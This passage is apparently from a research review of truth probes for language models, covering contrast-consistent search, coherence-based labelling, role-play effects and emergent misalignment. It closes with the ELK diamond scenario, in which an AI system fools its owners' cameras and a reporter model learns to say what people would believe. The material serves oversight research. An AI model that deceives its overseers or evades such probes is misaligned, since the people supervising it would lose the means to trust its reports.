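This supports Scott Emmons's earlier conclusion, based on Burns and colleagues' own figures, that the contrast pairs matter more than the loss. On its own it is fairly weak evidence, because any two methods that find truth will tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. Farquhar and colleagues also infer that later methods developed for other reasons may behave similarly.

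They have a better argument for that prediction. Suppose a new method adds more logical requirements, for example that a statement joined by "and" is true only if both parts are. This would rule out "Banana", which has no logical structure, but not the beliefs of a sensible person, which also obey these rules. Models may represent many such sets of beliefs, including those of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each could satisfy the extra requirements about as well as the model's own knowledge. Researchers disagree about how many such features a model has.

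### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, groups the questions and then applies the usual normalisation within each group. It forms the groups by averaging the two activations in each pair and running a clustering algorithm on the averages.

In the "Banana" example, the algorithm should put the "Banana" questions in one group and the "Shed" questions in the other. Within the "Banana" group, the combination is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the group's averages removes it. Truth remains because it varies within each group. The algorithm cannot group the questions by their answers, because truth has opposite values in the two halves of a pair and cancels when their activations are averaged.

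The table gives the accuracy on the tone of film reviews for Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues chose the words they inserted at random from a large vocabulary.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

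These are large gains, except for PCA on Alice's opinion. The method also helped on most of the five other models, though it made results worse for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The original problem was milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion reduced most CCS probes to chance, but only a few of them predicted her view.

Cluster normalisation made no difference on the three CommonClaim prompts, and Laurito and colleagues state that it does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. The method can remove a feature only if it shows up in the average of a pair's two halves. Alice's opinion does, because it is part of the prompt and so is the same in both halves. A feature for "most people would accept this statement" is high for "Do humans have five senses? Yes" and low for the same question with "No". It cancels in the average, as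 truth does, so the normalisation leaves it in place.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) is the method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that outperformed CCS in the comparison above. It works with the model's predictions instead of its activations, and it scores each candidate set of labels with the formula

score = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

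The first part is mutual predictability. The model predicts each label from the other labelled examples, and the score is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. With four examples and a probability of 0.9 for each label, the sum of the log probabilities is about −0.4. If the model can only guess, at 0.5 each, the sum is about −2.8. The second part counts pairs of labels that cannot both hold, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem both marked true. The weight α is usually 50, so predictability affects the score much more than consistency does.

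ICM starts by giving eight examples random labels. At each step it picks an example, assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and sometimes even if the score goes down, so that it does not get stuck early on. It keeps changes that lower the score less often as the search continues.

The researchers present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that too many features satisfy logical consistency. It would probably rule out labels based on "Banana" when the word is unrelated to the task, because a model is unlikely to predict "true" from "Banana". On TruthfulQA, a Llama model trained on ICM's labels scored within about a percentage point of the 92.0 per cent accuracy of one trained on the correct labels. The benchmark is full of popular mistakes, so ICM's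 labels evidently did not follow popular opinion. They could still have followed the opinion of well-informed people, which the benchmark's answers record. The researchers also could not check whether Llama had seen the benchmark during its original training.

A better test is a task on which the model outperforms people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators identified the man's post 60 per cent of the time. ICM was right about 80 per cent of the time, the same as training on the correct labels, so it did not just reproduce human judgements. However, people have only weak intuitions about such posts, so the method had no strong human opinion to find.

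On a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM's labels led to 68.0 per cent accuracy and labels from individual human annotators to 65.5 per cent. The correct answer was the majority vote of four people, so the higher score means better prediction of what most people would say. That is useful for training an assistant but is the opposite of what a truth probe is for.

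ICM also depends on salience. Its designers built a task to make it fail, in which a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun, but they asked a Llama model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It treats ICM and several related techniques as searches for the behaviour that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model, which is the same as the behaviour with the shortest description in that model's terms. If this is right, ICM finds truth when "true" is the simplest pattern the model can fit to the examples. For questions on which people are confidently wrong, "what people say" might be simpler.

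### Stress tests from 2026

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy, partly because truth is the most salient feature in them. They tested several label-free methods on datasets where it probably is not, using Llama 3.1 8B without chat training. In place of ICM they used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute. The model labels the examples several times, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found these labels about as accurate as ICM's.

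They also tested whether a probe trained on human labels for easy questions (which of two numbers is larger) would transfer to harder ones.

The first dataset consisted of mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added one of three distractors, which was unrelated to which solution was correct:

- a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers
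- extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops in one solution
- one solution in the past or future tense

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation and within 2 points with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar. This is a problem for anyone looking for the model's own belief, because the most damaging distractor was another person's opinion. Cluster normalisation did not noticeably help CCS or PCA here.

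In the other two datasets, the competing feature was already in the text. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except combinations of many PCA probes. A model with 8 billion parameters may contain little information about whether a politician's claim is accurate, in which case no method could find much truth, but a researcher without labels would still get confident-looking scores.

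The Civil Comments dataset contains news site comments labeled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other attributes. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the sexual explicitness labels. The probe trained on number comparisons failed in the same way on both datasets, so a few reliable human labels do not solve the problem.

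Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political value claims, such as that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. An ideal truth probe would give these claims middling scores because they have no agreed answer. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores across both kinds of text came from the mathematics. This share would be close to 100 per cent for an ideal probe and 50 per cent for one whose scores varied equally on both. No label-free method reached 60 per cent, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Confident scores on the political claims suggest that a probe is responding to something besides truth. CCS was responding partly to which dataset a text came from.

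Two remedies helped in some cases. One trains a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled number comparisons, in the hope that the labels will steer it away from irrelevant features. The other combines 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the top principal components. It adds them one at a time, reversing any probe that disagrees with the combination so far on more than half of the examples. A variant gives more weight to the probes that do best on number comparisons.

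Combining PCA probes was the remedy that worked on LIAR's factual question. Neither remedy worked reliably across the datasets, and one of the PCA combinations ranked the mathematics solutions worse than other methods did. Voting helps only if the probes make different errors. If a professor's opinion affects many of the probes, the majority vote will match that opinion.

One use Canavan and colleagues have in mind is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. No correct labels would exist to check the scores against, so a probe that tracked the wrong feature could keep producing plausible results until something went badly wrong.

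## Whose belief does a probe report when the model plays a character?

In the Alice experiments, the prompt described a character, and some probes tracked her opinion. The question gets harder when the model speaks as the character, because it then makes the character's claims itself. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this case. Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation can reverse a probe's readings, so that false answers score as true. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when models convincingly played Darwin or Marie Curie, a probe still scored most of the character's false beliefs well below true statements.

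### Conversations that reverse a probe

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. They put the answer "Yes" or "No" to a question into the model's turn themselves and read the activation at that word. This let them score both answers, whichever one Gemma would have chosen. They trained a logistic regression probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and summarised its scores with a margin:

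margin = sum over questions of [score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer]

The score is the probe's output before the sigmoid. In an invented example, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question then adds −2. A negative margin means the probe ranks wrong answers above right ones.

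The "opposite day" prompt made the margin negative, and a similar probe for ethical answers reversed too. To keep a new probe from just tracking the expected answer, the researchers trained it on the general questions with and without the prompt, and labelled the answers by the facts in both cases. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would get about half of this training set wrong.

They then tested the new probe on two longer conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma wrote neither script, but the researchers replayed both as though it had written the chatbot's side. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The effect appeared about a third of the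 way through the layers, where factuality first became readable, and lasted through the later ones.

Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model itself | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
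| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

A researcher using this probe to catch false statements would have missed the ones about chakras, because the probe scored them as true just when Gemma started making them. The consciousness result is harder to interpret than the chakra result because the labels count "no" as the factual answer to whether the model has subjective experiences, which is disputed.

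Several variations suggest that the reversal depends on the role the model plays. In one script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma's readings swung back and forth as it took each side, which a settled belief would not do. Readings changed much less after stories. The margin hardly moved when the model's turn contained a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved somewhat more when the story was about a conscious language model named Gemma. Gemma describes the chatbot in a story, but speaks as the chatbot in a replayed conversation.

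The researchers also extended the chakra conversation with one exchange in which the user mentions an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions regained much of what it had lost but did not become positive. The margin for general questions fell a little, which the researchers had not expected, but Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of those questions correctly.

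Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations change to fit the role, and they prefer this to saying that Gemma's beliefs change. Their evidence favours that view, but it does not show that Gemma keeps a separate, stable belief underneath. The retrained probe was meant to find a stable direction, but it was stable only against the one prompt in its training data. The probe could also be detecting a stance that Gemma holds only during a conversation, with no lasting belief underneath.

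### Label-free probes and interventions

Contrast-consistent search was less stable than the supervised probe. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that correctly classified at least 90 per cent of the held-out general questions when there was no earlier conversation. After a conversation, these probes often did worse than chance on its topic, and many also did worse than chance on general facts, on which the supervised probe had stayed accurate.

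Scores could fall below chance only because each probe kept its original sign. Burns and colleagues choose the sign on the test set, which would make a complete reversal look like perfect accuracy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers shifted Gemma's activations at the token before the answer, using a direction that made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same shift made "No" more likely on chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely. So an intervention tested in one long conversation may not have the same effect in another.

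The study covers only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. The researchers repeated the opposite-day result on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B but could not test the longer conversations on it. The model initially answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring change.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) describes a milder version of the same effect, in which one harmless instruction to adopt a viewpoint shifted many of a model's representations in a direction that matched the viewpoint's ideology. Truth may therefore be only one of several features that change when a model takes on a role.

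### Earlier statements as premises

Part of the reversal may be ordinary inference. If the text so far asserts that a chatbot has inner experiences, then "it experiences qualia" follows from the text, and a probe for truth in context should score it higher. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this effect on Llama 2 and OLMo, open model families that are small and old by current standards. They put one or more premises before a statement and recorded how the probe's score changed. For instance, "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the score of "The children are wet".

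One of their probes, a logistic regression at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, responded to premises even though it was trained only on questions without them. On school science questions, its average score was 0.50 without premises, 0.78 when the premises supported the proposed answer, and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

The probe's score also responds to context that should make no difference. Replacing the premises with random characters moved the score about as far as the real premises had, and unrelated premises moved it nearly as far. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved these errors.

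A model can trust a premise in its prompt or rely on its own assessment of it. Suppose the prompt states that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect. Only a model that trusts the prompt should change its view of when New York has its shortest day. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-trained version was more sensitive to what the text asserted than the version without that training. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when its own assessment differs. If this also holds for newer models, it would help explain why probe readings from a chat model follow a script that someone else wrote.

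Pushing the activations of the premises towards "false" in Llama-2-13b lowered the scores of statements that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points, so the model seems to use the direction when it draws inferences. Inference does not explain everything in Gemma, though, because a science-fiction story also contains many assertions and had little effect.

### Historical characters

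Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that person's mistaken beliefs as true. They used 15 characters: ten real people, including Darwin, Curie and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, a language model wrote 240 claims that are false today, 120 that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If a probe's score rises only for the first set, or falls only for the second, the character's beliefs are a likely reason.

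The researchers used four methods to give Llama 3.3 70B a character:

- a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that describes the person, period and style of speech
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the name
- further training on 300 answers in the character's voice
- Open Character Training, which starts from a written description of the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer replies that fit it, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself

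An automated judge also checked whether Llama took on the role. It found that Llama identified itself as the character in every reply when given a system prompt, in 98 per cent of replies after training on answers, and in only 50 per cent after 32 biographical examples.

The probe came from plain true and false statements with no chat formatting. The researchers then placed each test claim in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. Taking on a character lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including simple truths. At layer 30, a system prompt lowered the scores of false claims that the character would reject by 1.88 and of those that the character would accept by 0.91. The difference between the two changes is

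−0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97

Sturgeon and colleagues call this the protection gap. A positive gap means that the probe's scores fell less for the character's mistakes than for other falsehoods, but the probe may still rate those mistakes as false.

Their probe is also unreliable at layer 30 in this setting. On true and false statements in chat format, it performed at chance from layer 24 to layer 30 of Llama but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, so the gaps at layer 56 are better evidence. Those gaps were 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for 32 examples, 0.93 for training on answers and 0.56 for Open Character Training. The gap was positive for all 15 characters with the first three methods and for 14 with the last.

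Part of the gap does not depend on facts about the right character. At layer 30, 32 facts about the right character gave a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about the other characters and 0.33 for encyclopaedia facts. A context full of old biographies may make old ideas in general more plausible. On Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

The researchers measured how far claims moved towards truth on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. After Llama was trained on the character's answers, false claims that the character would accept averaged 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before training. Claims that are true today and that the character would accept averaged 0.86. Prompting, examples and training on answers did not lower the scores of truths that the character would have rejected,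 such as germ theory for someone who lived before it.

The endorsement probe, which separates the mistakes a character would accept from those the character would reject, was 95.2 per cent accurate. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's direction. The cosine similarity of two random directions would typically differ from zero by about 0.023.

A plain cosine similarity is weak evidence that endorsement and truth are separate, because it ignores how the activations vary. Ying and colleagues found that a version that accounts for this variation predicts almost exactly how well a truth probe transfers to other kinds of statement. The truth probe's scores are better evidence, because they hardly distinguish mistakes that a character would accept (−1.10 on average) from those the character would reject (−0.97). Accepted truths averaged 0.41. The endorsement probe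 may not detect a character's beliefs either. The accepted mistakes are superseded theories such as miasma, while the rejected ones include invented historical events, so the probe could be detecting whether a claim resembles outdated science.

### Does the model stand by the claim?

A probe's score doesn't show whether the model would act on a claim or defend it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three tests of what they call belief depth. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. They gave models the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, then asked for smart oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The second is robustness to self-examination and argument. The third is whether the model represents the claim the way it represents true statements.

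They compared ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact, including a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 written by another model, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that take the claim for granted. Both methods led the model to use most of the false claims in its work. Both also caused a standard truth probe at layer 35 to classify the false claims as true and the correct ones as false, except for the most absurd claims.

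Slocum and colleagues challenged both models by instructing them to say what they actually believed or by having a second model argue with them. The prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the model trained on documents usually maintained it. The standard probe had given nearly the same reading for a claim that the model would drop when challenged as for one that it would defend.

A different kind of probe could tell more of these cases apart. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate the false ones from genuine knowledge, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes detected most of the false facts, missing only plausible claims about recent events that the model had learned from documents. This suggests that one direction in the activations can represent a claim as true while another represents it as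 implanted. The second direction doesn't necessarily represent disbelief, since one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar split with another tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in the middle of a model into the words that it makes more likely in the output. They put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translation. The count was well above its usual level, even as the model processed text that treated the facts as true. That text came from a version of the model trained to believe whatever facts its prompt supplies, and the words hardly appeared in the translation of that version's activations. The lens detects only vocabulary,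 so it could miss doubt that takes another form.

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two of the belief-depth tests to their characters. In one, they had the model assert one of the character's mistakes, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on the mistaken claim. After training on the character's answers, Llama defended the character's mistakes 14.2 per cent of the time and reasoned consistently from them 34.5 per cent of the time.

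Playing a modest character could explain at most part of the low rate of defence, because the same models defended 64.9 per cent of the true claims that their characters would accept. They defended only 0.5 per cent of the mistakes that their characters would reject. The prompt for Darwin, for example, describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and Sturgeon and colleagues note that the model often gave up the claim while staying in character.

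The probe's scores correlated only weakly with this behaviour (0.21, at layer 30). The rate of defence rose from about 7 per cent for claims that scored one standard deviation below the average to 27 per cent for claims one standard deviation above it.

Open Character Training had a much larger effect on behaviour, and was the only one of the four methods that seemed to change what the model would argue for. After this training, Llama defended 62.3 per cent of the character's mistakes and reasoned consistently from 70.1 per cent of them, compared with 41.6 and 53.8 per cent for Qwen 3 8B. Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

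### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues used models trained on bad medical advice, which gave clearly harmful answers to between 6 and 12.6 per cent of open-ended questions, depending on the model. They then tested these models with false statements in 13 categories, most of them unrelated to medicine.

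In Llama, the largest shifts were for denials of historical atrocities and praise of the people responsible, which moved 28% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Ordinary factual errors moved 1%. Praise such as "Joseph Stalin was a great leader" is a value judgement, so a rise in its score might reflect approval rather than a change in factual belief. The denials are factual claims, so their shift is easier to interpret, and it was slightly larger than the shift for praise.

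Training also changed the direction that best separates true from false, so the researchers trained a new probe on each altered model. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions measures how far the direction turned. The table compares three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B, with all probe figures from layer 56.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Cosine of old and new directions | Defends false claims |
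|---|---|---|---|
| Character's answers | Within 0.04 of zero | 0.82 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.58 | 56% |

For the two kinds of character training, the shift is how far the character's mistakes move relative to other falsehoods. For emergent misalignment, it is how far the statements about atrocities move.

These comparisons depend on the layer. Sturgeon and colleagues' summary compares the 0.28 for emergent misalignment with 0.124 for Open Character Training, and the cosine of 0.58 with one of 0.97 for training on a character's answers, but the 0.124 and 0.97 come from layer 30. At layer 56 the differences are smaller, and Open Character Training turned the truth direction further than emergent misalignment did.

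The size of the shift also depends on how it is measured. For Open Character Training at layer 56, the shift was 0.20 with a new probe, 0.04 with the original probe and its original scale, and 0.39 with the original direction and a reset scale. For denials of atrocities after emergent misalignment, it was 0.29 with a new probe and 0.48 with the original one. Emergent misalignment therefore moved statements along the model's original truth direction, and the shift appears with either probe. The result for character training is less certain.

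The difference did not come from one model getting more training. When the researchers trained Llama on 7,049 examples of either kind, a character's mistakes moved by 0.17 and the statements about atrocities moved by 0.44. The character-trained model defended 3.3 per cent of the false claims, and the misaligned model defended 45.8 per cent.

The behavioural results are less specific to harmful beliefs than they look. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including simple errors of fact, so they may just have become more likely to defend any claim. One piece of evidence against this is that Llama defended its falsehoods 56 per cent of the time but ordinary truths only 35 per cent. The models did not reliably defend claims most often in the categories with the largest probe shifts.

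Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment gives a model a different worldview, whereas training on a character's answers points it to a character it already contains. Another explanation fits the persona selection model, which holds that a chatbot ordinarily plays a character called the Assistant. The character-trained models ran with a system prompt that named their role, but the misaligned models were still playing the Assistant, so their training may have changed the Assistant's views. A probe that reads the Assistant's beliefs would then show a large shift after emergent misalignment and a small one when the model plays another character. The data can't distinguish this explanation from a change in the model's own beliefs.

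### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the probe scores | "Yes" or "No" in reply to a question | A complete statement |
| Whose turn it is in | The model's | The user's |
| Training data for the probe | Answers in chat format | Plain statements without chat format |
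| What the context contains | The speaker's claims about the topic | A description or examples of the character |
| Measure | Right answers against wrong ones | Change in one set of falsehoods against another |

The topic of the questions probably accounts for most of the disagreement. In the chakra conversation, the model's side already contained claims about chakras before the researchers asked about them. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts told the model that it was Darwin in 1882, but did not tell it that aether exists. In this respect, their test claims are closer to Lampinen and colleagues' general questions, for which the probe readings also stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect, because Darwin would have disagreed with the model about aether, while the chatbot in the chakra conversation had no reason to dispute basic science.

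The results with implanted facts support the same conclusion. Slocum and colleagues wrote prompts that asserted the false claim itself, with supporting details, and their truth probe's scores reversed. One reason is that a probe's score for a statement rises when earlier text supports it, as Schouten and colleagues found in their work on premises. These findings suggest that a truth probe's scores depend more on what the context asserts than on who is speaking. The main evidence that the speaker also matters is that scores swung during the two-sided argument even though both sides' claims stayed in the context throughout.

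Results could also depend on whether the claim is in the user's turn or the model's. When "Yes" appears in the model's turn, a probe can detect whether it is the right answer for the current speaker, which would make the probe sensitive to the role. A statement in the user's turn is someone else's claim, and the character might not have responded to it yet. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they used Slocum and colleagues' method, which puts the statement in the model's turn, so the choice of turn is an unlikely explanation on its own. However, they did not test a bare "Yes" or "No", and the activation at that token may carry more information about the reply than about the claim.

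The measures could also lead to different conclusions about the same activations. Suppose that, before role-play, a true claim scores 2 and two false claims score −2 each. Afterwards, the true claim scores 1, the falsehood that the character accepts scores −2.5 and the one that the character rejects scores −3.5. The accepted falsehood has dropped by 0.5 and the rejected one by 1.5, so the protection gap is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1, which is evidence that the character's beliefs had some influence. But the true claim still scores 3.5 higher than the accepted falsehood, so a researcher who looked only for reversals would report that the probe still separated true from false. Neither study relies on absolute scores, which is sensible because both right and wrong answers drifted towards "non-factual" in the consciousness conversation, and even simple truths scored lower in the historical study.

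Researchers could test both explanations by having the model play Darwin and argue for the aether for several turns, then probing that claim and Darwin's other mistakes at both token positions. If the topic explains the disagreement, the probe's output should reverse only for the aether claim. If the token position explains it, the output should reverse for all the claims when the probe reads the model's own "Yes" or "No".

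Lampinen and colleagues' results support the claim that a probe can report the current speaker's position on a subject under discussion, even after training meant to make it ignore the expected answer. Sturgeon and colleagues' results support a narrower claim, that giving a model a character is usually not enough to make a truth probe report everything the character believes. Their test also cannot show whether the probe reads the model's own belief or modern opinion, because both reject the aether that Darwin believed in.

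## Why might the ambiguity grow as models come to know more than people?

Researchers can tell whether a probe follows Darwin's opinion about the aether because they know that he was wrong. They cannot write a similar test for a mistake that everyone alive still makes. This matters little while a model knows no more than the best-informed people, because a probe that reads the model's beliefs gives nearly the same answers as one that reads those people's beliefs. Once a model knows things that no person knows, the two probes disagree on questions whose answers nobody can check.

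In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem, named it ELK, and explained it with a story about a diamond.

### The diamond and the camera

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so they build an AI system to do it. Its main part is a model called the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

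This procedure rewards videos that look good, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or makes the camera show an old picture rates as highly as one that stops the thief. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that because a sufficiently sophisticated system might fool every camera. They also think it is dangerous to depend on a security system that searches for ways to deceive its owners.

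The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not predict what the camera shows afterwards. So the owners add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If its answers are honest, people can reject every plan that involves tampering, even if they do not understand how the tampering works.

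The owners can train the reporter only on cases they understand. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault and label what happened, since any tampering would be obvious. They have to hope that the reporter also answers honestly when the tampering is too clever for them to notice.

### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how this hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, but that the two nets have different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's variables might instead record what is at every point in space.

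The direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the point in space where the diamond is and checks which of the person's options covers that point. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal in four invented cases.

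| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief fails to open the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

On cases that people label correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so these cases don't favour the honest reporter. If the perfect fake gets into the training set, its wrong label favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they think the equal loss is worrying enough even when every label is right. Truth probes face the same identification problem on ordinary facts.

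### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues treat finding a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad reporter. The breaker has to show that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and that the predictor has the information to do better. They reject a proposal after a single plausible failure, because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become.

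One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer is then penalized, because its answer contradicts the operator's correct label. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, matches the operator's labels and still misses an attack that uses a fact about transistors that no person knows.

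Another proposal is to use AI assistants to teach people more science so that they can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. Even then, gradient descent, the process that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than anyone can explain it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with one that could also explain why proteins fold as they do. The second might need far more training. With limited training, people's understanding could therefore lag behind what the predictor has learned, and a reporter that simulates the best-taught people would pass every test.

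The most ambitious proposal, imitative generalisation, skips the teaching and searches directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions, which people then adopt. The breaker replies that the best model for predicting the video may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who used it could predict the footage without being able to say where the diamond was.

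Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching a model's concepts to people's, and ARC's announcement of their work describes this mapping as the core difficulty. They do not think the task is hopeless, arguing that if aliens gave us the code of a simulation we lived in, we might recognise which parts corresponded to everyday objects much faster than we could have discovered the code ourselves.

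When the labels come from the vault's operator or from people taught by AI assistants, the breaker responds by proposing a simulation of a better-informed person. Truth probes would have the same problem. If researchers replaced crowd workers' labels with specialists' labels, a probe could no longer score well by tracking public opinion, but it could score well by tracking specialist opinion.

### Penalties that might favour the honest reporter

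Even if the data cannot separate the two reporters, other parts of training might still favour the direct translator. For example, training could penalise complexity, computing time or the use of variables that the predictor computes late, or it could require consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues argue that such changes are still not enough. A penalty helps only if it is smaller for the direct translator than for the other reporter, which depends on how the predictor works.

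A complexity penalty favors the simpler of two equally accurate reporters. In the table, complexity is the number of rules a reporter needs, and the figures are invented.

| Predictor | How it represents the diamond | Rules for direct translator | Rules for human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One variable for "diamond on pedestal" | 10 | 10,000 |
| Better | The contents of every point in the room | 1,000 | 10,000 |
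| Far better | Physical quantities that do not single out objects | 50,000 | 10,000 |

A more accurate predictor may need more variables and finer ones. To translate a concept such as "diamond", the direct translator then has to contain a more elaborate combination of them. The human simulator needs only the predicted video, which has the same format for every predictor, and a description of how people interpret videos, which does not change when the predictor improves. Its size therefore stays at 10,000 rules, and the penalty starts to favour it somewhere between the second predictor and the third.

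The human simulator could even get simpler. A predictor that has to forecast guards' actions must already represent their beliefs, and a reporter could report those beliefs directly without simulating anyone.

The weak step in this argument is the assumption that the translation has to grow. A far better predictor might still keep a convenient variable for the diamond, perhaps because thieves and guards care about it and act according to where it is. The table shows that the translation could grow, which is all the breaker needs, but it is not evidence that it will.

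Penalizing computing time seems more promising, because the direct translator reuses the predictor's work while the human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning. But simulating the person is faster if the translator must go through a billion variables to locate the diamond and the person needs only to glance at the video.

Penalising late variables is meant to stop the human simulator from using the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. A simulator could get around this by working out from earlier variables what the camera will show. If the predictor represents the guards' beliefs before it computes the video, those beliefs are also early variables.

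Requiring consistency rules out reporters that contradict themselves, for instance by placing the diamond both on the pedestal and in the robber's pack, but not those that simulate a sensible person who has been fooled, because that person's beliefs are consistent with each other. Farquhar and colleagues object to adding logical requirements to CCS for the same reason.

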